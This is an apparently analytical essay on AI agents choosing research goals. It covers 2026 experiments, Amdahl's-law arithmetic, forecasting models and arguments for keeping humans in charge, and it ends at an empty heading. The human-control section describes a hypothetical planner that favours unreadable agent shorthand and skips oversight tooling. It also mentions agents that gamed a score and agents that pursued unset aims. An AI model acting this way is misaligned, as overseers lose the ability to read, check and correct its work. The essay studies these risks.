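Both of Anthropic's projects gave agents a score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the full account of the Princeton-led experiment, in which agents had no such score. The experiment used two unpublished AI papers, whose authors supplied the questions and later rejected the agents' answers. The account classes the weak-to-strong project, which Anthropic had called open-ended, among tasks that a program can verify.

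The first question was whether researchers can break down a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into traits, and measure and control each one by changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. For the second, the agent had to design a detector for a failure in some models that make predictions from tables of data after seeing a set of labelled examples. These models become less accurate, without any warning, when new data stops resembling the examples.

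The agents received no hints about promising approaches, but their briefs were detailed. The second brief specified the detector's inputs and output, and required that the method depend on something special about this type of model. The agents therefore received a goal and much of its specification. They also received a measure, the standard review form of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On the form's scale of 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

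Some of the reviewers' complaints were about execution. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found it dense and so full of qualifications that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. Its main text had no graphs of results, while the original paper had 15 figures. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected to irrelevant engineering details and inconsistent notation. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the code was public. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and the conference could have rejected them unread for that alone. A good editor could have fixed most of these problems in a few days, but the papers would still have failed.

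The more serious complaints were about judgement. In the personas paper, the agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that seemed hand-picked to Africa, and the results did not hold up when the agent expanded the list to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of that trait, after training the model on text full of such words. A model trained this way could hardly fail the test, and Africa called the measure potentially circular. He also thought the agent failed to produce the harmful behaviour it wanted to study largely because it used small training sets it had made itself.

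The detector agent tested several signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Nguyen accepted the individual results, which matched his own experience, but called it "a huge leap" to draw a general conclusion from a handful of failures. The agent then recommended a different test, which he said was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another.

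Nearly all of these faults lie in choosing measures, data and conclusions for a goal that someone else had set. They are failures of research taste in the wide sense, but most are not failures of judgement over goals. Two complaints come closer to being about goals. Africa wrote that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, which was to create a space of traits that people could search and use in training future personas. The agent described such a space without showing what new things anyone could do with it.

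The detector agent went further and changed the goal. It had been told to build an alarm, but it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals offered nothing to build one from. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they required the agent to submit a paper, which may have encouraged this. Still, the agent had thin evidence for giving up on the original question. It considered six approaches and dismissed them all within the first fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left.

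It is not always clear what kind of fault caused a failure. Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model. They may have had a poor sense of time, as Kirgis and colleagues suspect, or misjudged how far the paper was from being good enough. When the team repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little to test the best one properly. Members of the team disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or got locked into early conclusions.

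Before the main runs, the team asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Seven correctly predicted that if the agents failed, the cause would be creativity and judgement, and only one named execution. Nine out of eleven also expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of technical errors it couldn't resolve, but that did not happen. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem they met except one bug in the software that ran them.

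Some of the core team are known to doubt that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They have published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. The specific complaints, such as the circular measure, are convincing regardless of the team's views. It is less clear how far the results apply to models released since. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest system.

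### Twenty leads out of 200,000 genes

In biology, an agent came closer to choosing its own subject. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced an early result from the company's new life sciences laboratory. The laboratory searches DNA data for protein families that nobody has described, generates hypotheses about them and tests those hypotheses in experiments. Anthropic says Claude found the enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

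According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed an odd arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria, where a series of short, repeated pieces of DNA sat next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and the other for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

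The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Earlier studies had identified it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic says Claude appears to have been the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as features of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

People chose the field and wrote the initial instructions, and human scientists did all the laboratory work, but Anthropic says the agents decided which leads to pursue. That gave them more say over the goal than agents had in any of the AI projects. They picked 20 genes out of 200,000 and had no score for how interesting each one was. Their choice resembles a biologist's decision to spend the next year on one strange cluster of genes, which is a choice of research goal.

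Claude did have a precedent to follow. According to Anthropic's announcement, scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. That story appears many times in the biology literature, so any model trained on that literature has good reason to flag repeats beside an enzyme gene. A young biologist would look for them for the same reason and would still get credit for it. But it is easier to recognise a pattern that once led to a great discovery than to see promise in one that never has.

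Feng Zhang, an outside scientist who helped pioneer CRISPR, said that the identification of the repeats was "genuinely intriguing" and deserved further investigation. But Anthropic released his remarks, and it announced the finding before other scientists had reviewed the preprint.

A few days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen cast doubt on the claim that Claude had made the discovery independently. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

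If nothing from the Copenhagen team's conversations reached Anthropic's agents, the team's account strengthens the case for Claude's judgement. The agents would have taken less than a day to pick out a system that specialists had already chosen to study. That would be better evidence of a good choice than a favourable comment, because the specialists had committed their own work to studying it. If something did reach the agents, through training data or the instructions, the specialists chose the question and the agents at most rediscovered it.

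The two findings would match under either possibility, so the match can't show which is true. The exact instructions, the agents' logs and a record of what went into Claude's training would be stronger evidence. It would also be much harder to attribute the choice to one leaked idea if biologists who didn't know where the other nineteen leads came from rated them well above a random selection of similar genes.

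### Binding targets and mathematical problems

Other scientific results have firmer outside confirmation but provide less evidence about who chooses the goals. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) described a test in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 per cent of its individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

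Whether a protein binds is a matter of fact, so this result is more solid than a reviewer's opinion. But once someone has named a target, the goal and the test are both fixed. The experiment shows that Claude can find a method for work that has usually taken specialists weeks or months. A laboratory first has to answer the separate question of whether a drug against that target would help any patient.

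In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by AI. Correctness is easier to separate from importance in mathematics than in most sciences, because a proof-checking program can confirm every step of an argument without anyone deciding whether the theorem was worth proving. Mathematicians have also written down many open problems, so a model could work through hundreds of them without having chosen any of them.

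For this reason, the number of manuscripts is no evidence about judgement over goals. We can't tell from it who selected the problems, how many attempts failed, or who decided which results to publish. Solving a famous problem would be a remarkable achievement in finding methods, but the people who posed it would deserve the credit for seeing that it mattered. There would be evidence of judgement over goals if a model produced a new question and answered it, and mathematicians then began to use the answer in their own work.

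### Has an agent picked its own problem and impressed outsiders?

Kirgis and colleagues list two older projects that come close to this. AI Scientist-v2 generated, carried out and wrote up its own studies, and three of its manuscripts went to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference. Reviewers, who did not know who had written them, scored one above the threshold for acceptance, and the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that a major language-research conference accepted a paper from its system, Zochi, the same year, although people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

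Outsiders approved of the work in both cases, but a submission has to suit the meeting's subject, so even a system that proposes its own studies works within limits that people set. Kirgis and colleagues also note that such papers are cheap to produce. A developer can submit many and announce only those accepted. Acceptance is also a noisy signal. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

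None of these projects is a clear case of an agent choosing a problem from options that people had not already narrowed and producing a result that outsiders valued. The enzyme system comes closest, but its independence is disputed. This is only weak evidence that agents would choose badly, because hardly any of the projects let them choose. A company that wants to demonstrate what its agents can do has a strong reason to pick a problem with a clear measure of success.

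| Project | Who chose the problem? | Who set the measure of success? | Who chose the method? | Who judged the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision (April) | Anthropic's researchers, because it had a clear score | The researchers | The agents, from vague starting directions that people gave them | An automatic score; people disqualified entries that gamed it |
| Ten alignment failures (August) | Anthropic | Anthropic, using public benchmarks | The agents, mostly adapting published techniques | Automatic tests, with a Claude model looking for cheating |
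| Two unpublished AI papers (summer) | The papers' authors | The authors' briefs and a conference review form | The agents | The authors, who rejected both papers |
| Protein binders (August) | Anthropic set the design task | Whether the protein bound to its target | Claude | Laboratory tests by two outside firms |
| Enzyme system (September) | People chose the field; the agents picked 20 leads, but a Copenhagen scientist disputes their independence | Nobody set a score for what counted as interesting | The agents for the search, people for the laboratory work | Anthropic, with favourable remarks from one outside expert and no peer review at the time of the announcement |

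## How much does AI research speed up if humans keep choosing the goals?

In most of the research agents carried out in 2026, people chose the problem and agents did much of the work that followed. Anthropic raises the objection that this arrangement may not lead to much faster progress, because choosing which problems to work on may matter most. On this view, a Claude that can't choose problems well would be a capable assistant but couldn't drive AI progress on its own.

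Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thinks the growth in AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, but isn't "a great leap". It also quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote of a "hype train" among the big AI companies. The magazine notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few days before it published its report, which is a good reason to check the company's figures but doesn't show that they are wrong. Giansiracusa's point matters more here. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research could have sped up far less than eightfold.

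Anthropic replies to the objection that AI rarely advances through sudden insight, and that Claude is now good at the incremental work done between major ideas. It adds that its argument would hold even if Claude never developed good research taste. If setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each person can concentrate on directions and steer far more work than before. Anthropic says this implies "compounding acceleration". It gives no source for the single-digit figure, but we can work out what would follow from it.

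### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and a share s of that time goes on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as choosing the goal. If AI makes the remaining work k times faster, that work takes (1 − s)/k, and the whole project takes

s + (1 − s)/k

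The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/s. The table shows what happens when choosing goals takes 5 per cent of the original time.

| Speed-up of all other work (k) | Speed-up of the whole project (S) | Share of the shorter project spent on choosing goals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
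| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% |
| No limit | 20 | 100% |

With a twentyfold speed-up, a laboratory could do twenty years of research in one. So Anthropic is right that research could move very fast by today's standards with people still choosing every goal. But the limit depends heavily on the exact share. A "single-digit" share could be anything from 1 per cent, which limits the speed-up to 100-fold, to 9 per cent, which limits it to 11-fold.

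The law gives less support to the claim that the acceleration compounds. Going from agents that work ten times faster to agents that work a hundred times faster makes the whole project 2.4 times faster. The next tenfold improvement adds only 17 per cent, because by then human decisions take up almost all of the project's time. To keep gaining, the laboratory has to shorten that part too. People could still make the decisions if, for example, agents collected the evidence and estimated the cost of each option before they met.

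*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether gains compound. Each AI system must help build the next, and each new system must either take less effort than the last for a similar gain or achieve more with the same resources. Research can speed up and still fail this test. For example, if each improvement takes twice as much work as the last but has three times as many agents working on it, improvements arrive sooner even though they are getting harder. Economists have found research effort rising and research productivity falling across many industries, which is some reason to expect AI improvements to get harder too.

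### Processors, reviewers and unread proposals

In Amdahl's law, s is the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, which includes more than choosing goals. An experiment that needs a week on the processors still needs a week even if an agent writes the code in a minute. Suppose that choosing goals takes 5 per cent of a project and waiting for experiments takes 25 per cent. The maximum overall speedup is then 3.3 times, compared with 20 times if choosing goals were the only part that AI didn't speed up.

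*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on final training runs. Anthropic says that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on how fast a laboratory can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how quickly it gets the results. This supports Anthropic's claim that brilliant ideas are a small part of the work, but it also suggests that faster agents will often have to wait for the same processors.

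Agents can shorten the queue by making each run more efficient. In Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speed-ups of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

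People also have to check what agents produce. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. That still leaves many bugs for human reviewers to find.

People may also have more choosing to do. According to Anthropic, its staff now have far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, and somebody has to sort through them. If this sorting doubled the time people spent on goals, from 5 to 10 per cent of the project's original length, the maximum speedup would halve from 20-fold to 10-fold. People could decide faster, but they would probably decide worse.

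The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that people and agents take turns. In practice, a research lead can think about the next project while agents work on the current one. If the two overlapped completely, agents working ten times faster would speed up the project 10.5 times instead of 6.9, though the limit would still be 20 however fast the agents became.

The formula also describes finishing a fixed job sooner, but agents do some work that nobody would otherwise have started. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years. No one was going to spend four years on this, so the fixes didn't bring research forward by four years. Figures for time saved can easily overstate the importance of such work.

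### When choosing well matters most

Amdahl's law accounts for how long people take to choose goals, but not for how well they choose. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas, one worth 10 units of progress and the other nine worth 1 unit each. Each idea takes the same amount of work to try. Someone who chooses perfectly tries the best idea first and gets 10 units from it, while someone who chooses at random gets 1.9 units per idea on average.

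| Ideas the laboratory can afford to try | Perfect choice | Random choice, on average | Advantage of perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 11 | 3.8 | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 14 | 9.5 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 19 | 19 | None |

Choosing well matters most when a laboratory can try only a few of its ideas, and makes no difference when it can try them all. Agents that write code quickly and cheaply let a laboratory try more of its ideas, which moves it down the table, provided that it has the processors to run the experiments. But agents also propose ideas. Suppose they raise the number to a hundred, with ten worth 10 units each and ninety worth 1. A laboratory that can still try only two gets 20 units from perfect choice and an average of 3.8 from random choice. Judgement has become more valuable because the number of ideas has grown without a matching increase in processors.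 Anthropic's surplus of ideas suggests it may be in this position, although Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year.

The advantage also depends on how unequal the ideas are. If the best of the ten were worth only 2 units, a laboratory with the resources to test two would get 3 units by choosing perfectly and 2.2 on average by choosing at random. Anthropic says that most progress is incremental, which implies that the ideas are fairly equal in value. If so, poor judgement would slow research only a little.

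The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, offers some evidence for this. The Decoder, reporting on a METR study of the contest, says that 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster. That averages about 4.4 per cent per improvement, though a few may have been much larger.

METR also interviewed two of the most active contributors and found that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If that was more than half their time, someone who could have picked the successful ideas in advance would have progressed more than twice as fast. No one has such foresight, and people learn from failures, so this overstates what better taste could have achieved. Still, it shows that choosing which ideas to try can matter a lot even when progress is incremental and no single idea matters much.

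More agents can't always make up for worse judgement. In a discussion of why a few AI researchers earn so much, Epoch AI observes that quantity doesn't easily replace quality in some kinds of work, such as a race, where several slower runners can't stand in for one sprinter. When choosing experiments, quantity helps more if trials are cheap. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project did well by trying many things and keeping what scored highest. But a company choosing its main research programme for the next two years can make only one or two attempts, so it is near the top of the table however many agents it has.

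### How forecasters model research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives research taste a larger role than most forecasts do. It defines taste as an AI system's skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, which combines judgement over goals with next-step judgement. The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with that of the company's best human researcher, and the company no longer needs people for AI R&D. In the third, AI systems improve themselves. If people kept choosing the goals at a laboratory because AI never matched them at it, the laboratory would complete the first stage but not the second.

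The model calculates research effort by multiplying taste by the rate at which the laboratory can run experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and computing power, so automating more of the coding helps less and less as processors run short. Better taste gets more out of each experiment without needing extra processors. The forecasters therefore expect better taste to be the main cause if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly without more computing power.

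The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, so the second researcher would make 3.7 times as much progress from the same number of experiments. AI systems are placed on the same scale, where each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. Effective compute is the computing power that today's methods would need to train an equally good AI system.

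It is hard to know how far this scale extends beyond people. By this formula, a system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have a taste of about 45, but we have no evidence that ideas 45 times as good exist. The model caps taste, but the level of the cap is also a guess.

How the model combines people's taste may matter more while humans are still in charge. It averages taste across a company's researchers, with AI replacing anyone it surpasses. This probably gives too little weight to whoever sets the direction. A research director with excellent judgement changes what hundreds of others work on, but in an average she counts as one person. A company could therefore keep much of the benefit of good human taste by leaving a handful of people in charge of its goals, even after AI had surpassed most of its staff.

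One of the model's biggest uncertainties is how much automated coding alone would speed up a laboratory's research. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. That range includes both Anthropic's optimistic case, where choosing goals takes 1 per cent of the work and nothing else limits the speed-up, and the limit of 3.3 times in the example with waiting time.

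The forecasters also considered whether better taste could keep accelerating progress after full automation, without more computing power or coding. In the median case it couldn't, and each doubling of the speed-up took 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. The forecasters say that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the 38 per cent mostly reflects their uncertainty.

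AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier forecast from 2025 that was bolder about coding, estimated that a "superhuman coder" would make algorithmic progress five times faster than people working without AI. Such a system is defined as one that can carry out experiments, and the definition leaves out having ideas and setting priorities. The factor of five may still include some help with choosing what to study, because two of the forecasters expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*.

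The newer model puts full automation of coding about five years later than the old one. Roughly two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI will help before that point. The forecasters found that they had not properly allowed for software improvements becoming harder to find.

Other forecasters don't model taste separately. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. That is reasonable if coding and taste are the same ability applied to smaller and larger tasks, but the idea studies and the Princeton-led experiment suggest that an agent can be much better at one than at the other. The METR paper accepts that progress after automation could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development far more efficient.

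Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, avoids having to model taste at all. He asks how much faster a company's employees would have to run for the company to benefit as much as it does from AI. Employees who ran three times faster would also choose goals three times faster, so an AI system that was excellent at coding and useless at choosing might get a modest score. Greenblatt then converts this labour acceleration, Y, into overall AI progress. He assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from software and that a shortage of computing power cancels a share t of the gain:

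Overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (Y − 1)(1 − t)]

With Y = 3 and t = 25 per cent, progress is 1.6 times as fast. For Y = 10 he guesses about 3.2 times, because computing power becomes a tighter limit as labour speeds up. Without any such limit, the figure would be 4.6 times.

Greenblatt's formula adds the fast and slow parts together, whereas in Amdahl's law the fast part has to wait for the slow one. If software were two-fifths of a single job and became ten times faster, the job would speed up 4.6 times under Greenblatt's formula but only 1.6 times under Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law fits a single project better, because choosing a goal usually has to come before the work on it. Greenblatt's formula is closer for a laboratory with a long list of good problems, because agents could work through the list for months before anyone had to add to it. Mathematics has many such lists, but problems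 in AI R&D go out of date quickly.

### How fast research is actually going

Anthropic says the length of the tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months before. But the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending could have accelerated progress even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

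Anthropic's own assessments of AI's contribution are more cautious. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 concluded that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In *Claude Opus 5*, a blog post on the card, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that models now get top marks on Anthropic's tests of autonomy, which leaves the company relying on impressions.

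The August Risk Report estimated that research as a whole was not yet twice as fast, while staff reported in March that their output had increased fourfold. If AI makes the work it helps with four times as fast (k = 4) and research as a whole less than twice as fast (S < 2), Amdahl's law puts the share of work that AI doesn't speed up (s) above a third. If staff overestimated and the true increase in output was threefold, that share is still above a quarter. So it seems to be much larger than the single-digit share of work that Anthropic assigns to setting directions.

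This calculation is rough, because the two figures come from different months and staff may have counted output of little value, but it suggests that choosing goals is not what slows research most now. Processors and review probably account for part of the remaining delay, and ordinary work that agents still do badly may too. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

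Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to go on accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

- The return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They estimate this at 1, because in the historical data both the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research roughly tripled each year.
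- The increase in research effort from a more capable AI model, which they don't know.
- The increase in capability from more efficient algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5 using Epoch AI's index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

The unknown quantity therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI R&D more than about 15 per cent more productive.

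The actual gain per point was estimated by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive. If research as a whole is less than twice as fast, the gain is below 4.5 per cent per point.

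However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the current rate would be 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, and cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

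The paper leaves a full model of research taste to future work, but it does name a "lack of taste" as one reason why agents might help with only some parts of research, so that a shortage of human labour holds back the rest. It also works through a similar case with two algorithms that a model needs, where AI can improve only one of them. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

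1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A can never exceed A₁, however good the second algorithm becomes, and this limit has the same form as Amdahl's law. Progress speeds up while the second algorithm improves, then stalls unless AI starts to help with the first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many researchers now say that agents reach only the low-hanging fruit.

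Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If so, people who kept choosing the goals could still decide how long a spurt of progress lasted, by directing agents towards the algorithms that were limiting overall progress. They might also lose that role sooner than they expected. In the paper's example, a narrow system trying to raise a benchmark score discovers a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could help AI with the broader kinds of research it had been bad at.

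## What changes for human control if AI systems choose research goals?

AI systems may one day choose research projects better than people do. Whether a laboratory should then let them choose also depends on whose values they would follow, because predicting a project's results accurately isn't enough to decide whether those results are worth wanting.

Companies already pass over projects that they expect to succeed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company could make its models better at mathematical research if it focused on that. He says it doesn't make this a priority because it considers recursive self-improvement more urgent, along with automating alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Someone who cared more about mathematics could accept every forecast behind that decision and still choose to prioritize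 mathematics.

### A successful agenda that the company didn't want

A company might want its agents to work through the night on long tasks and its staff to be able to check the work in the morning. It might ask a planning agent to pick two of four projects, but mention only better performance on long tasks in its instructions.

| Project | Chance of success | What happens if it works |
|---|---|---|
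| Let agents keep notes in a compressed shorthand | 80% | Agents work for much longer, but people can't read the notes |
| Write better practice tasks | 70% | Agents work for longer |
| Teach agents to stop and ask when instructions are unclear | 60% | Agents make fewer wrong assumptions but finish less overnight |
| Build a tool that helps staff check a night's work | 50% | Staff catch more mistakes, but the agents' scores stay the same |

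Suppose the planning agent's forecasts are exactly right. It picks the two projects most likely to succeed, the shorthand and the practice tasks, for an expected 1.5 successes. If the company's managers had considered all four projects, they would have picked the practice tasks and the checking tool, for an expected 1.2 successes. After twenty such rounds, the agent would have about 30 successes from 40 projects, while a planner that shared the managers' priorities would have about 24. Anyone who compared the two planners by success rate would keep the agent, even though the other planner chooses the projects the managers would want.

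The results probably wouldn't alert the managers either, because they would show agents working for longer and scoring higher. Nobody would have built the checking tool, and the managers might not notice it was missing until an agent did some damage and nobody could read its notes to find out why.

Even a manager who noticed the pattern couldn't tell what caused it. The agent may have taken its instructions too literally. It may have learned in training to favour whatever is easy to score, since, as Pachocki says, current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Or it may favour projects that leave it with less supervision. Clearer instructions would help if the agent had been too literal, but might not change an agent that was avoiding supervision. The manager could learn more by changing the options, for example by offering a checking tool with a 90 per cent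 chance of success. If the agent still turned it down, it wasn't choosing based on the chance of success. But this test works only if the agent doesn't recognise it as one.

Pachocki's essay distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI system tries to achieve the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles and acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. He accepts that the boundary is blurry, because taking a goal seriously includes working out the intentions behind it. The planning agent followed its instructions, so it arguably had goal alignment but not value alignment. A laboratory that lets AI systems choose goals has to rely much more on value alignment, because it gives them less of a goal to follow. In several incidents in 2026, agents pursued aims that nobody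 had set, which shows initiative but not good judgement.

### Reasons to keep people in charge

People who set the direction of research also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and so how much risk everyone else bears. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy while it strengthened security and monitoring. A planner trained to maximise research progress would have had reason to advise against the pause. Even if it had forecast the lost progress perfectly, someone would still have had to decide how much progress the extra safety was worth.

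A mistake in a goal also tends to do more damage than a mistake in carrying it out, because it affects all the work that serves the goal. A bug in a script, for example, may spoil only one test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this point to measures of alignment. People currently devise the measures, as they did in the weak-to-strong project, and agents try to raise the score. If agents also devise the measures, an unnoticed flaw in one will carry over into every later project that uses it.

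Shared mistakes can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but may all rest on the same assumption about how agents work. If each paper had a one in five chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If the shared assumption were the only thing that could be wrong, that chance would be one in five. Human researchers share assumptions too, but the problem would probably be worse in a laboratory where copies of one model chose all the questions.

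Handing over goals may also be hard to reverse, because people lose skills they no longer practise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this loss to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most. A laboratory that let agents choose its goals for five years might no longer have anyone able to choose them.

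Even if humans keep authority, very few people can hold it. Chan and colleagues point out that if a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them. Researchers who object to a project can now argue, refuse or leave, and the company needs at least some of them to stay. It wouldn't need their cooperation if agents did the work.

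### Reasons to delegate

Waiting for people delays research, and in safety research the delay could do serious harm. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, fears most that AI will greatly speed up work on capabilities while the work of making those systems safe still depends on "slow, scarce humans". If a committee took a week to approve each new line of safety research and agents finished the research in a day, seven of every eight days would be spent waiting for approval.

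But Carlsmith's argument doesn't require people to give up authority. He distinguishes automating alignment research at the level of top experts from "hand-off", the point when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research sound and safe. Before that point, agents could keep working while people reviewed the results and stepped in only when they found a problem. Such a veto would take little time, but people would have to notice the problem, and the managers in the example probably wouldn't have. And at present, choosing goals doesn't seem to be the main thing slowing AI research.

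Competition may push companies to delegate whether or not it is wise. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks greatly accelerating deep learning research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. Companies could face the same pressure to let AI systems choose research goals. If one company's agents pick projects in an hour, a rival that picks them at a weekly meeting is at a disadvantage, even if both would prefer to keep their meetings. This pressure explains why companies might delegate, but it is no reason to expect good results. If anything, it supports rules that bind all companies at once.

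A stronger argument for delegation is that people often choose research goals badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a "luminiferous aether" that carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. Company directors also have commercial reasons to put products ahead of safety. A capable and well-aligned system might notice a danger that everyone had neglected, or recommend ending a profitable line of work.

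But a laboratory could count on this only if it knew the system was well aligned. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Until one has, laboratories can get much of the benefit by asking the system for advice, since a warning about a neglected danger is useful even if the system has no power to act on it.

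Keeping people in charge also slows research more for some decisions than for others. A laboratory makes few decisions about whether to scale up or release a model, so people can take their time over them without much delay. It makes thousands about which experiment to run next, and agents already make many of those. The hard cases are in between, such as which projects to fund this quarter. People can review these decisions now, but there could soon be more proposals than they can read.

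### How approval becomes a formality

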